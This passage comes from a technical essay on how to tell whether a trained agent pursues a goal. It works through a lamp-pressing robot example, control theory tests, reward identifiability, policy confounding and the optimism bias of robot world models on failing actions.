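If the volunteer isn't controlling a cursor, the two variances are about equal and S is near 0, though in short runs it ranged from −1 to +1. For a controlled cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor moved a fifth to a tenth as much as expected.

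Anyone who picked the cursor whose movement correlated most closely with the handle's would have chosen the wrong one. The handle's correlation with the controlled cursor was normally below 0.1, because the volunteer cancelled nearly all of that cursor's movement. The handle's correlation with the other cursors, which it affected only as a side effect, ranged from 0 to 0.8.

In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) turned this into a general procedure, the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter picks a variable, disturbs it, and predicts what the disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. If the actual effect is much smaller, the experimenter looks for what is opposing the disturbance and for the sensor it relies on, then blocks the sensor. The variable counts as controlled only if the opposition then stops. In the four-cursor experiment, covering the chosen cursor with a strip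 of cardboard ended the volunteer's control of it, while covering the others had no effect.

In the lamp example, the experimenter could wait until the first press lights the lamp and then turn it off. The lamp would stay dark if nothing opposed this, but the robot presses again, and the lamp ends up lit 90% of the time. The experimenter could also disturb the click by muffling the switch. The expected number of clicks then drops from 1.1 to 0, and the robot does nothing to restore them. The test therefore distinguishes the light from the click, which the forecasts could not do. It also gives the right result for a spectator model, which opposes no disturbance, and a stale forecast can't affect the result because the test doesn't use forecasts.

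Pressing again when the lamp goes dark could still be a habit from training. Another of Powers's experiments comes closer to showing a goal, because it changed how the handle worked. In the extreme version, the handle's effect on the cursor reversed near the centre. A few volunteers complained that the handle was broken, but when their usual movements stopped working, they changed them to jump across the reversed region and kept holding the cursor steady. The equivalent test for the lamp robot is to replace the switch with a cord.

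### Where opposition misleads

A variable can resist disturbance without anything controlling it. Powers gives the example of a statue that doesn't tilt when pushed because an iron rod props it up from behind. Some variables also recover by themselves, as oxygen does in the simulated active inference agents of *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026). Oxygen's return to normal is therefore not evidence that the agent was seeking it.

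The experimenter can also get the variable slightly wrong. In a more elaborate version of the statue, the base tilts to counter every push. Its sensors are strain gauges in the base, so the system controls the distribution of weight, and the statue stays upright as a result. The lamp robot might likewise be controlling the reading of its light sensor. If so, it would leave the lamp dark when someone shone a torch at the sensor.

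The test can find only variables that the experimenter thinks to test. In a setup with four cursors and one handle, Powers counted 16 static features of the display that a volunteer could control, such as the distance between two cursors. A volunteer who kept two cursors level let both wander up and down together, so an experimenter who tested each cursor separately could wrongly conclude that the volunteer controlled nothing.

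The test still can't detect an agent's wishes about the weather, because an agent can't oppose a disturbance to something it can't affect. Opposition also doesn't show whether the agent wants something as an end or as a means. A robot that recharges whenever someone drains its battery may care only about the lamp and want the charge as a means to that end.

Even when an agent clearly defends an outcome, the reason may be unclear. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* compares simulated agents that give more weight to signals from their bodies with agents that have stronger preferences about their bodily states. Both changes can have the same effect on survival, so the paper concludes that fitting a model to an agent's behaviour can't show which change caused it.

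### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared all four systems as trained networks in one environment, with predictions for both controllable and uncontrollable outcomes. Several studies cover parts of this comparison. *Optimistic Risk Perception* simulates a biased believer, and Torresan and colleagues built agents that have preference priors and learn how their grid world works. Schubert and colleagues varied who made the choice, but measured learning rates instead of forecasts.

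Engineers also routinely disturb trained controllers. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) applies noise, sudden lasting changes and brief shocks to controllers' observations, their actions and the external dynamics. It measures the drop in performance, which shows how robust a controller is but not which variables it defends.

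The missing experiment could be run in a small grid world with a reward that the agent can affect, a reward that it can't, and an unrewarded side effect. The experimenters would disconnect the agent's usual means of affecting outcomes partway through, and disturb each outcome in turn. Until someone runs this experiment, the case against the controllability test rests mainly on arithmetic. This shows that an accurate forecast can pass the test, but not how often trained networks pass it for that reason.

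## What can predictions about untaken actions reveal?

An accurate on-policy forecast of 0.99 for a lit lamp is the same whether the robot wants the light, wants the click or presses out of habit. We can also query the robot's predictor about what would happen if the robot did something else. Networks' predictions about untaken actions are often wrong, but if they are correct, they show what the robot's actions bring about. How much they show depends on how much of the robot's behaviour the query changes.

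### Changing one action

The mildest question changes a single action and then lets the robot return to its policy, which is what an action value describes. If the lamp robot waits once, the probability of a lit lamp falls only from 0.99 to 0.9, because the robot will press at its next chance. With more chances, one wait matters even less:

| Chances to press | Acts as usual | Waits once, then acts as usual | Never presses |
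|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0 |

With five chances, a critic that is off by 0.01 can't show that waiting makes any difference, even though only pressing lights the lamp. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) points out that the expected return after an action depends on the policy in all later states, so it doesn't directly reflect that action's effect.

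The problem is worse for agents that make many decisions per second. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that takes one action for a short time h and then follows its policy. The value of doing this differs from the ordinary value by an amount roughly proportional to h:

Q_h^π(s, a) − V^π(s) ≈ c·h

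The number c depends on the state and the action but not on h. If an agent decides ten times as often, the differences are a tenth as large, but its critic's errors may be as big as before. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) notes that as h approaches zero, every action's value becomes the same as the value of the state itself.

Dividing the difference by h makes it easier for an agent to learn which action is best, but the result still describes a brief departure from the agent's usual behavior followed by a return to it. Predicting the whole range of possible returns helps a little. Wiltzer and colleagues prove that in some random environments the distance between the two distributions of returns shrinks only in proportion to √h, which is 0.1 when h is 0.01.

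A single action can matter a lot when the agent can't recover from it. If the robot's first press fails and it then wastes its last chance, the probability of light drops from 0.9 to 0. One-step questions are therefore useful for finding actions like this, but they can miss things the agent relies on all the time.

### Changing the whole plan

To rule out a recovery, the question must also specify all of the robot's later actions. One way is to list them in advance, for example "wait, wait". An action-conditioned world model can answer by predicting one step at a time, each time taking the next action on the list as input. The forecast for a lit lamp is then 0.

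A robot following a fixed list of actions can't respond to events. With the list "press, press", it presses a second time even if the lamp is already lit. There are also too many lists to try, since even two actions over 20 steps allow more than a million.

A substitute policy, which is a rule such as "never press" or "toss a coin at every chance", avoids both problems. The forecast is then the value function of that rule. Comparing the forecasts for two policies also gives an estimate of the control part without the need to run the second policy.

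### Asking about any signal

General value functions put such questions into a standard form. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, define one by four choices: a policy π, a signal r to add up along the way, a final payment z, and a rule γ for when to stop counting. The answer is an expected total:

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[sum of r until stopping, plus z at the end | action a now, π afterwards]

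None of the four has to match what the agent is doing or what its training rewards. In a board game whose only real reward is for winning, setting r to 1 for every move and z to 0 gives a prediction of how many moves are left. The stopping rule can also differ from the end of the task. For example, a runner's spouse may care less about when the race ends than about when the runner gets home for dinner.

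For the lamp, let π be "never press", r be 0, and z be 1 if the lamp is lit at the end of the episode. The predicted value is 0 if the robot waits now and 0.9 if it presses once and then never again. If r is 1 for each click and z is 0, the prediction is about clicks instead. Murphy gives a loud bang and a tree in the camera image as other possible signals.

An agent can learn many of these answers at once from a single stream of experience. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) used a small wheeled robot that had 53 sensors and could drive forward, reverse, turn either way or stop. They asked what each sensor would read, over three time scales, if the robot repeated each of these five actions indefinitely, which makes 795 questions (53 × 5 × 3).

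Ten times a second, the robot either picked a random action or repeated its last one, with equal probability, so it mostly didn't follow the behavior its predictions were about. Each action provided a little evidence about the 159 questions that concerned it. About every five seconds, the researchers interrupted the robot, made it repeat one action for five seconds, and compared the readings with the predictions. After 7.3 hours, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the readings. In a later experiment, the robot learned about a thousand different policies. Testing each one would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the errors from the learning process.

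This robot made hundreds of reasonably good predictions about actions it wasn't taking while it wandered at random. It could predict how turning on the spot would affect the temperature of its motors without having any goal concerning their temperature. Sutton and colleagues distinguish between learners that only predict what happens under a given policy and learners that find which actions would maximize their own signal. The second kind contains something much like a goal, but it becomes a goal of the robot only if the robot takes those actions.

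### What the three readings predict

A favourable number inside the lamp robot could be an accurate forecast, a biased forecast or a preference prior. The table gives the number for a lit lamp in each case. The biased forecast uses the gambling simulation's rule, which weights good outcomes by e.

| Reading | Acts as usual | Waits once | Never presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |
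| Optimism bias | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Preference prior | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a design that keeps the preference prior separate from the forecast, the prior doesn't change, because it specifies how probable light should be whatever the robot does. The robot's ordinary forecast drops to 0, so a tester has to know which of the two numbers they are looking at. If a single model both predicts and motivates, it might predict light even without a press, or it might represent light as requiring a press and treat "never presses" as very unlikely.

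A forecast that stays at 0.99 when the action changes doesn't prove that an agent has a preference prior. A spectator model that doesn't take actions as an input also gives 0.99 every time, because it can't distinguish one action from another.

The forecast for never pressing is a poor test for optimism if the lamp would then stay off, because the optimistic rule leaves a probability of 0 unchanged. Suppose instead that a housemate switches the lamp on with probability 0.2 if the robot does nothing. An accurate forecast for never pressing is then 0.2, but the optimistic rule gives 0.40. A robot that overrates only its own presses would also forecast 0.2, because this forecast doesn't involve any presses. Forecasts for never pressing can therefore distinguish general optimism from overconfidence in one's own actions.

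No row of the table shows why the robot presses. The robot that wants light, the robot that wants clicks and the robot with a habit all give 0.99, 0.9 and 0 if their forecasts are accurate. An action-conditioned spectator model gives the same values if it has seen enough recordings of idle evenings.

### Working back from values to rewards

Action values contain more information than a single forecast, because they imply a reward for each action. Rearranging the definition of the action value gives:

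R(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − γE[V^π(s′)]

In the case with the lamp alone, the reward is 1 when the lamp lights, and γ = 1. At the start, pressing has an action value of 0.99. With probability 0.1 the lamp stays dark and the next state is worth 0.9, so the expected value of the next state is 0.09. The reward for pressing is therefore 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9. The reward for waiting is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If training also rewards dry weather, an extra 0.3 appears at the final step whatever the robot does, so the calculation finds a reward that the controllability test misses.

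*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, for a fixed policy in a known environment, reward functions over states and actions correspond one-to-one with action-value functions. The rewards can be computed from the action values Q as r = (I − γP^π)Q, where γ is the discount factor and P^π is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next.

The critic's values show what it learned to predict, which is the training reward if training worked. They don't establish what the policy pursues, since a critic's values and an agent's behaviour can conflict, as they did in CoinRun. A spectator with recordings of the robot and its rewards can also train a critic on them and get the same values, 0.9 for pressing and 0 for waiting.

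Errors in the critic also distort the calculated rewards. If the critic values a dark lamp with one chance left at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the calculated reward for waiting at the start becomes 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. The robot then seems to dislike waiting, but only because the critic slightly overestimates the value of the next state.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

If we have only the behaviour and not the critic's values, many more rewards fit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, and some of these have odd effects on its behaviour. One safe kind is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

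γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the last is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every action value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant.

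Suppose the state "dark, one chance left" has a potential of 0.5 and all other states have a potential of 0. The robot now gets a reward of 0.5 for entering that state and loses 0.5 on leaving it. The action values at the start are still 0.99 for pressing and 0.9 for waiting, and the robot behaves exactly as before, even though the immediate reward of 0.5 for waiting looks like a preference for being in the dark.

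*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much uncertainty about an agent's reward remains under different kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. An optimal policy is the least informative. It fits any reward under which the same actions are best, so light might be worth 1 or 1,000 to the robot. A noisier agent reveals more, provided that its mistakes become rarer in a known way as they lose more reward, because their frequency then shows how much reward they lose, but its behaviour still can't rule out potential-based shaping.

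We can rule out shaping by assumption, but this means assuming part of what we wanted to find out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes fixing the reward of an "anchor action" in advance. If we assume that waiting always gives a reward of 0, the robot that likes darkness is no longer a candidate.

Even exact action values can't distinguish a reward for lighting the lamp from a reward for pressing. Skalse and colleagues show that action values fix only the average reward for an action, not how it is divided among the possible results. A reward of 1 for a press that lights the lamp has an average of 0.9. A reward of 0.9 for every press at a dark lamp, whether or not it works, has the same average and gives the same action values throughout.

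If the bulb is dead, a press earns nothing under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action has different effects in a new environment, the rewards that fit the old action values can imply any average reward for that action. The proof requires that the reward for an action can depend on the state that follows, as a reward for lighting a lamp does.

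### A reward function for any predictor

Shaping also helps to explain a recent result about language models. A language model gives each possible next token a score f(s, a), where s is the text so far and a is the token, and turns the scores into probabilities π(a|s). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a reward function can be recovered by treating these scores as action values, even if the model was trained only to predict text. The proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts.

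The algebra is short. These are "soft" action values, which give the agent some credit for acting randomly, so the value of a state is V(s) = ln Σₐ exp f(s, a). Adding a token to a text has a certain result, and with γ = 1 the reward is:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with Φ = −V. The remaining term is ln π(a|s), the log of the probability the model gave the token, so the model's "reward" for a token is high when the model assigns it a high probability.

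*LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from a similar derivation that pretraining gives a language model an implicit reward function that reflects the logical consistency of its data. That seems too strong, because the algebra works for any predictor that gives every token nonzero probability. If a predictor were trained on beginners' chess games, its reward function would favour typical beginners' blunders. A predictor isn't necessarily pursuing a reward just because its forecasts can be written as a reward function. The reward function may still be useful for training another model if the text it came from was good.

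### Choices mix goals with beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how rewards lead to actions in people would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Most methods assume that people choose the most rewarding actions, apart from some random errors.

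People also act on false beliefs. In an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of the short one past a doughnut shop. Perhaps she wants to avoid temptation. But if there is also a noodle shop that is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues built a program that accounts for preferences, beliefs and weakness of will together. It gives weight to both explanations, as human judges do. In another case, somebody eats at a doughnut shop two times out of three, and the program still gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the vegetarian café.

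According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning an agent's goals and the assumptions about its behaviour together from the same data always allows degenerate solutions if the learner prefers explanations that are simple overall.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's mistaken belief can lead a learner to infer the wrong goal. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real layout, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

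Their solution scores each clip by the rewards within it plus the person's own estimate of what will follow from its last state:

score = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

The false belief then affects V but not r. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two simulated people with the same goal but different beliefs about the walls compared short clips. The method recovered the same reward function from both, though it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out of the comparison. The simulated people followed the choice formula exactly, which real people may not do.

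Beliefs about the robot's skill also affect which behaviour people prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. Two people may care equally about speed and safety, and disagree about which road to take only because one trusts the driver more. In an experiment, changing what human raters believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

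A robot that keeps pressing a dead switch raises the same problem. It may want the click, or it may want light and not know that the switch is dead. Its predictions about what pressing will do can help us tell which. If it still predicts light after a press, we learn little about its goal from its persistence. But if it predicts darkness and presses anyway, it isn't pressing for the light.

### A silent switch and a dead bulb

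Distinguishing a reward for light from a reward for clicks requires situations where one occurs without the other. Skalse and colleagues suggest that evidence from several environments could narrow down the possible rewards. Here, two modified lamps would be enough, one with a silent switch and a good bulb, and one with a clicking switch and a dead bulb. If the robot presses the switch whenever the lamp is dark, the silent lamp gives light with probability 0.99 and no clicks, while the clicking lamp gives two clicks and no light.

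The robot first needs a chance to learn what each switch does, perhaps by watching someone try both. Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about what causes what, so an experimenter should check that the robot predicts 0.99 for one switch and 0 for the other before interpreting its choice. The experimenter should also swap the lamps' positions between trials, in case the robot always goes left.

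| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses the silent switch wherever it is, and predicts light there | Light, or something that comes with it, matters more to it than two clicks | Whether it wants the light itself, a high reading on its light sensor or a warm bulb |
| It chooses the clicking switch, although it predicts no light there | Clicks, or something that comes with them, matter more to it than light | Whether it also cares about light |
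| It chooses the clicking switch and predicts light there | Its prediction is wrong | What it wants |
| It always goes to the same side | It has a habit that overrides any preference in this test | Whether it has a goal in other situations |

The robot might care about both outcomes. If light is worth u and each click is worth v, choosing the silent switch shows only that 0.99u is greater than 2v. The experimenter can measure interest in clicks alone by offering two dead bulbs, one with a silent switch and one with a clicking switch. Neither choice produces light, so u cancels out, as V does when two clips end in the same state. A robot that reliably picks the clicking switch wants clicks, or something else that differs between the two switches.

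### Changing the forecast

The robot's choices show what it does, but not whether it uses its forecasts to decide. An experimenter can test this by changing a forecast inside the network and watching what the robot does next. Suppose the robot is choosing between the silent switch and the clicking one. Without changing the lamps, the experimenter swaps its two forecasts of light, so that it now predicts 0 for the silent switch and 0.99 for the clicking one.

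If the robot now goes to the clicking switch, its forecast of light helps determine its actions, and a higher forecast makes an action more attractive. A spectator model can't pass this test, because it takes no actions. The experimenter can then restore the light forecasts and swap the click forecasts instead. If the robot's choice stays the same, the click wasn't what attracted it.

The change has to affect the options differently. Adding 0.1 to the forecast for both switches shouldn't change the choice of an agent that compares them, just as the reward for dry weather doesn't. Raising a critic's value for the current state is therefore a poor test of whether an agent relies on its forecasts.

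PlaNet chooses plans by predicting where they lead, so changing its predictions should affect its actions. In an agent trained with PPO, changing the critic's output should have no effect on the agent's actions if the actor never uses that output. In many agents, though, the actor and critic share layers, and changing a shared layer might alter the action directly, without going through the forecast.

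A robot that behaves the same after its forecast is changed may still have a goal. Its network may contain a second copy of the forecast, or it may have chosen an action before the change takes effect. It may also have learned to respond to broken switches without predicting anything. A robot that pulls the cord when the switch stops working has light as its goal in that situation, whether or not any part of its network forecasts light.

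If the robot starts to behave erratically, the experimenter may just have damaged the network. Swapping two numbers that the network already produces, such as 0 and 0.99, is safer than inserting values that never occur in normal use. As a further check, the experimenter can make an equally large change to the weather forecast, which should not affect which switch the robot chooses.

Changing a forecast can also help to separate ends from means. The robot may predict a current in the wire as well as light, and raising its forecast of a current for one switch may attract it to that switch. The experimenter can then raise the forecast of a current while holding the forecast of light at 0. If the attraction disappears, the robot wanted the current only for the light. The same test can check whether the robot wants the light only for something the light leads to, such as the reading on its sensor.

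## Why are predictions about untaken actions often wrong?

The lamp robot presses whenever the lamp is dark, so its records contain no cases where the lamp was dark and the robot didn't press. A world model trained on those records has no examples of what would happen if the robot never pressed. Its prediction can be badly wrong even if the model fits every record perfectly.

### One action per situation

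Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of this. Suppose that every recorded action is the one that a fixed policy π picks in situation x. Take any predictor f(x, a) that uses both the situation and the action, and build another one that ignores the action:

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The action in every record is π(x), so h and f make the same predictions on the records and have the same error. The records therefore give no reason to prefer the predictor that correctly represents the action's effects.

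For the lamp, h is like the spectator model, which doesn't take actions as an input. h predicts a lit lamp with probability 0.99 even for a robot that never presses.

The proof shows only that a network could ignore the action. A network may still take the action into account, because it uses the same parameters in every situation and may have learned from other situations that things stay put when nobody touches them.

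Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested how much a trained world model relies on the action by shuffling actions between recordings and measuring how much its prediction error grew. After training on 200 simulated control tasks, the model was tested on ten new ones, where shuffling raised its error by only 12%. (They count the action as ignored if the increase is below 10%.) They then trained it further on 50 runs of each new task. After that, shuffling raised the error by 142% if the runs came from people playing, 100% if the actions were random, and 55% if the robot did nothing. The idle runs, which helped least, contain one action per situation, like the lamp robot's records.

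Records of two different actions from the same situation are more useful, provided that one succeeded and the other failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, p. Its logarithmic loss on the pair is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, while a predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. With m such pairs among n records, ignoring the action therefore adds at least (2m/n) ln 2 to the average loss. For ten pairs among 1,000 records, this is only 0.014, so training weakly favours learning what the action does.

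Recording a variety of actions isn't always enough either, because the robot had reasons for choosing them. The lamp robot sometimes waits, but only when the lamp is already lit. In its records, light follows 100% of waits and 90% of presses, so a model without the lamp's earlier state as an input would predict light more often after waiting than after pressing. Statisticians write P(lit | wait) for the probability of light when the robot waited in the records, and P(lit | do(wait)) for the probability if someone made it wait. At a dark lamp, the second probability is 0. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that a predictor fitted to recorded actions doesn't automatically predict the results of imposed ones.

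### The Frozen T-Maze

An agent's policy can create misleading patterns in its data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze.

The agent starts at the left and sees a signal that is either green or purple. A green goal and a purple goal are at the far end. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other one, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it apparently has to remember the colour all the way.

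With practice, the agent settles on the shortest routes. It moves up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple. Because the two routes don't overlap, its location from then on reveals the signal. An agent on the upper route must have seen green, so it can forget the colour and still reach the right goal every time.

To make this precise, let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent keeps. Φ is a Markov representation if it predicts the reward and the next value of Φ as well as the full state does, for every state and action. In the maze, this takes both the signal and the location. A π-Markov representation has to do the same only for the states that policy π visits and the actions that π might take there:

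R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

After the first step, location alone meets this weaker standard for the best policy. A forecast based on location is then exactly right as long as the agent keeps to its routes.

Policy confounding means that these predictions would change if someone set Φ(s) directly. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy gets +1. If someone puts it there without regard to the signal, it gets +1 or −1, and the average is 0 if the two colours are equally likely. The usual policy makes the location and the reward occur together, although the location doesn't cause the reward.

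Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle. The ice pushed agents from the upper route to the lower one and vice versa. These positions also exist in the ordinary maze, and an agent that remembered the signal could have walked back to the right goal, but the trained agents could no longer choose correctly.

Early in training, the agents' returns rose in both mazes. Their returns in the icy maze fell only later, once they had committed to their favourite paths. So the agents had at first learned something about the other route. They apparently kept the signal while they were still trying different routes, and lost it when it stopped making a difference.

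The same thing can happen when the agent sees everything it needs. In another of the mazes, each observation gives the agent's column and row, but the best route never enters the bottom row. PPO agents learned to ignore the row coordinate, and failed when a diversion forced them into the bottom row. The agent's own behaviour created this misleading pattern, unlike in CoinRun, where the designers had always put the coin next to the wall.

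More varied training data helped. DQN, which also learns from old experience, did equally well with and without ice when it kept the last 100,000 steps. When it kept only 10,000, nearly all of them came from recent, similar policies, and its performance on ice dropped. Making it act at random 10% of the time fixed this. PPO also held up on ice when 20% of its actions during training were replaced with random ones, but random actions were not enough in a task where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

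These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues don't estimate how common the problem is in realistic ones. They also measured returns instead of forecasts. But a critic that tracks only location would fail in the same way, predicting success for an agent that the ice had just pushed onto the wrong route.

### Rare actions and absent ones

The training method affects how much an agent learns from the few unusual cases it meets. In the key task, suppose the agent fails to track whether it has the key and observes only that it is next to the door. It has the key on 99% of such visits, and always moves towards the door. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, moving towards the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so its average value is 0.99.

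If training scales each update by the action value, the common case gives an update of 1 and the rare case gives 0, so the agent learns nothing from arriving without the key. If training uses the advantage, the common case gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the rare case gives 0 − 0.99 = −0.99. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves the general version of this:

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − P^π(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q^π(s, a) − Q̃)

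Here Q̃ is the average action value of the other state-action pairs that look the same to the agent. The first factor is small for common pairs and close to 1 for rare ones. In three simple environments, agents trained with action values failed when they left their usual paths, but agents trained with advantages did not.

Using the advantage can't fully solve the problem, since PPO normally uses it too and still failed on the ice. Suau finds that details such as the batch size also matter. If the agent never reaches the door without the key, there is no rare case to give weight to.

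World models have the same weakness, and planning makes it worse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an environment in which one action leads to a region where every step gives a reward of 1, and another leads to a region where every reward is negative. The recorded policy almost never takes the second action, so errors about that region barely affect the model's training loss. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in part of that region, and a planner that uses the model then goes there every time, which resembles maximisation bias.

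An agent that treats two different states as one can correctly discover that an action is good in one state, then wrongly expect it to be good in the other. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a rarely tried action earns 2 in a common state but loses 2/ε in a state that the agent reaches with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, taking the action in both states earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 on average. The agent may have had no reason to tell the states apart, because they were worth nearly the same under its old policy.

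One remedy is to change the policy slowly. Each update may multiply an action's probability by no more than C and no less than 2 − C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 1.2% in one update, so new data can correct the model before the action becomes common. An agent built this way did as well as PPO or better on a set of Atari games. The rule keeps the agent away from the model's worst errors, but it doesn't make the model's predictions about untaken actions more accurate.

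Another remedy is to give rare actions more weight in training. Each action's weight is its desired frequency divided by its recorded frequency. If the lamp robot waited at a dark lamp once in 100 times, counting each wait 50 times (0.5/0.01) and each press about half a time would give the two actions equal influence. If the robot never waited, the calculation would be 0.5/0, and no weight could supply the missing examples. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish low support, which reweighting can correct, from absent support, which requires somebody to carry out the action and record the result.

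They also provide a check on whether to trust a planner's decision, based on the model's measured error and how well the data cover the actions being compared. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed the check fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. The realism of the model's videos did not indicate how good the decisions were. In one case, a sharp video showed a robot arm reaching its target with an action that actually missed, while a model with blurry, ghostly images picked the best action.

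### Robot world models that predict success

Developers train many robot world models on video of successful demonstrations, because failed attempts are rare in the data or filtered out. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests what these models predict for actions that should fail. It defines optimism bias as the proportion of these actions for which the model predicts success. The reported score, failure preservation, is 100% minus that proportion.

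Each failed action is a successful one altered in one of six ways: the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, shakes on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots on the way in. The starting image stays the same. A vision-language model judges the resulting video, and models used this way agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

The benchmark covers 12 models. Seven of the results show the pattern:

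| Model | What it receives | Completes ordinary tasks | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B after more training on one robot | motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B after more training on one robot | motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | text | 96% | 56.4% |
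| Wan 2.1 | text | 58% | 87.2% |

The extra training, mostly on successes, made the 2B DreamDojo model much better at ordinary tasks but much worse at showing failures. Afterwards, the model predicted success for about 77% of the actions that should fail. The larger 14B version preserved even fewer failures.

Yang and colleagues suggest that these models combine a strong expectation based on the scene with weak evidence from the action:

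p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

Suppose the odds of success based on the scene alone are 20 to 1, because nearly every recorded attempt in such a scene succeeded. If taking the action into account divides those odds by 5, the model still predicts success at 4 to 1. The results fit this explanation, but they don't test it directly.

Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Wan 2.1 preserves the most failures, but it shows success in only 58% of ordinary tasks, and a model that is bad at depicting success will seldom depict it by mistake. The two columns also count success differently. Before its extra training, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 14% of ordinary tasks, yet its other score implies that it predicted success for 51% of actions that should fail. The models that take text are given a description of the failure, which may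 be a stronger hint than a slightly different list of motor commands.

The altered actions may not always fail, since Yang and colleagues infer failure from the physics of the task. When Xu and colleagues carried out the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, only 484 of 1,680 attempts failed. Even at the highest strength, just under half failed. The robot and tasks were different, so these figures don't transfer to MiraBench, but they are a good reason to run an action before calling a prediction of success wrong.

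### Training on actions that fail

Xu and colleagues studied Cosmos Policy, a network that chooses a robot arm's actions and also predicts future images and a value. On a group of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, its values averaged 0.605 for action sequences that succeeded and 0.602 for sequences that failed. About 80% of the failing sequences got a value above 0.5, which the researchers count as optimistic.

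Their method for repairing the model, CureWM, starts from recordings of successful runs:

1. Keep the first part of the run as it is, and alter the actions from some point on, at several strengths.
2. Carry out the altered actions and record whether the task succeeds.
3. Train the model further on both the failures and the successes, together with its original data, without changing its architecture or training method.

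The added data consisted of 242 failures and 580 successes. On new test cases, the proportion of failing sequences with a value above 0.5 fell to 30% in the main model and to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. In the main model, the gap between the average values of successful and failing sequences grew from 0.003 to 0.282. The probability that a randomly chosen successful sequence had a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one rose from 0.495, roughly chance level, to 0.743.

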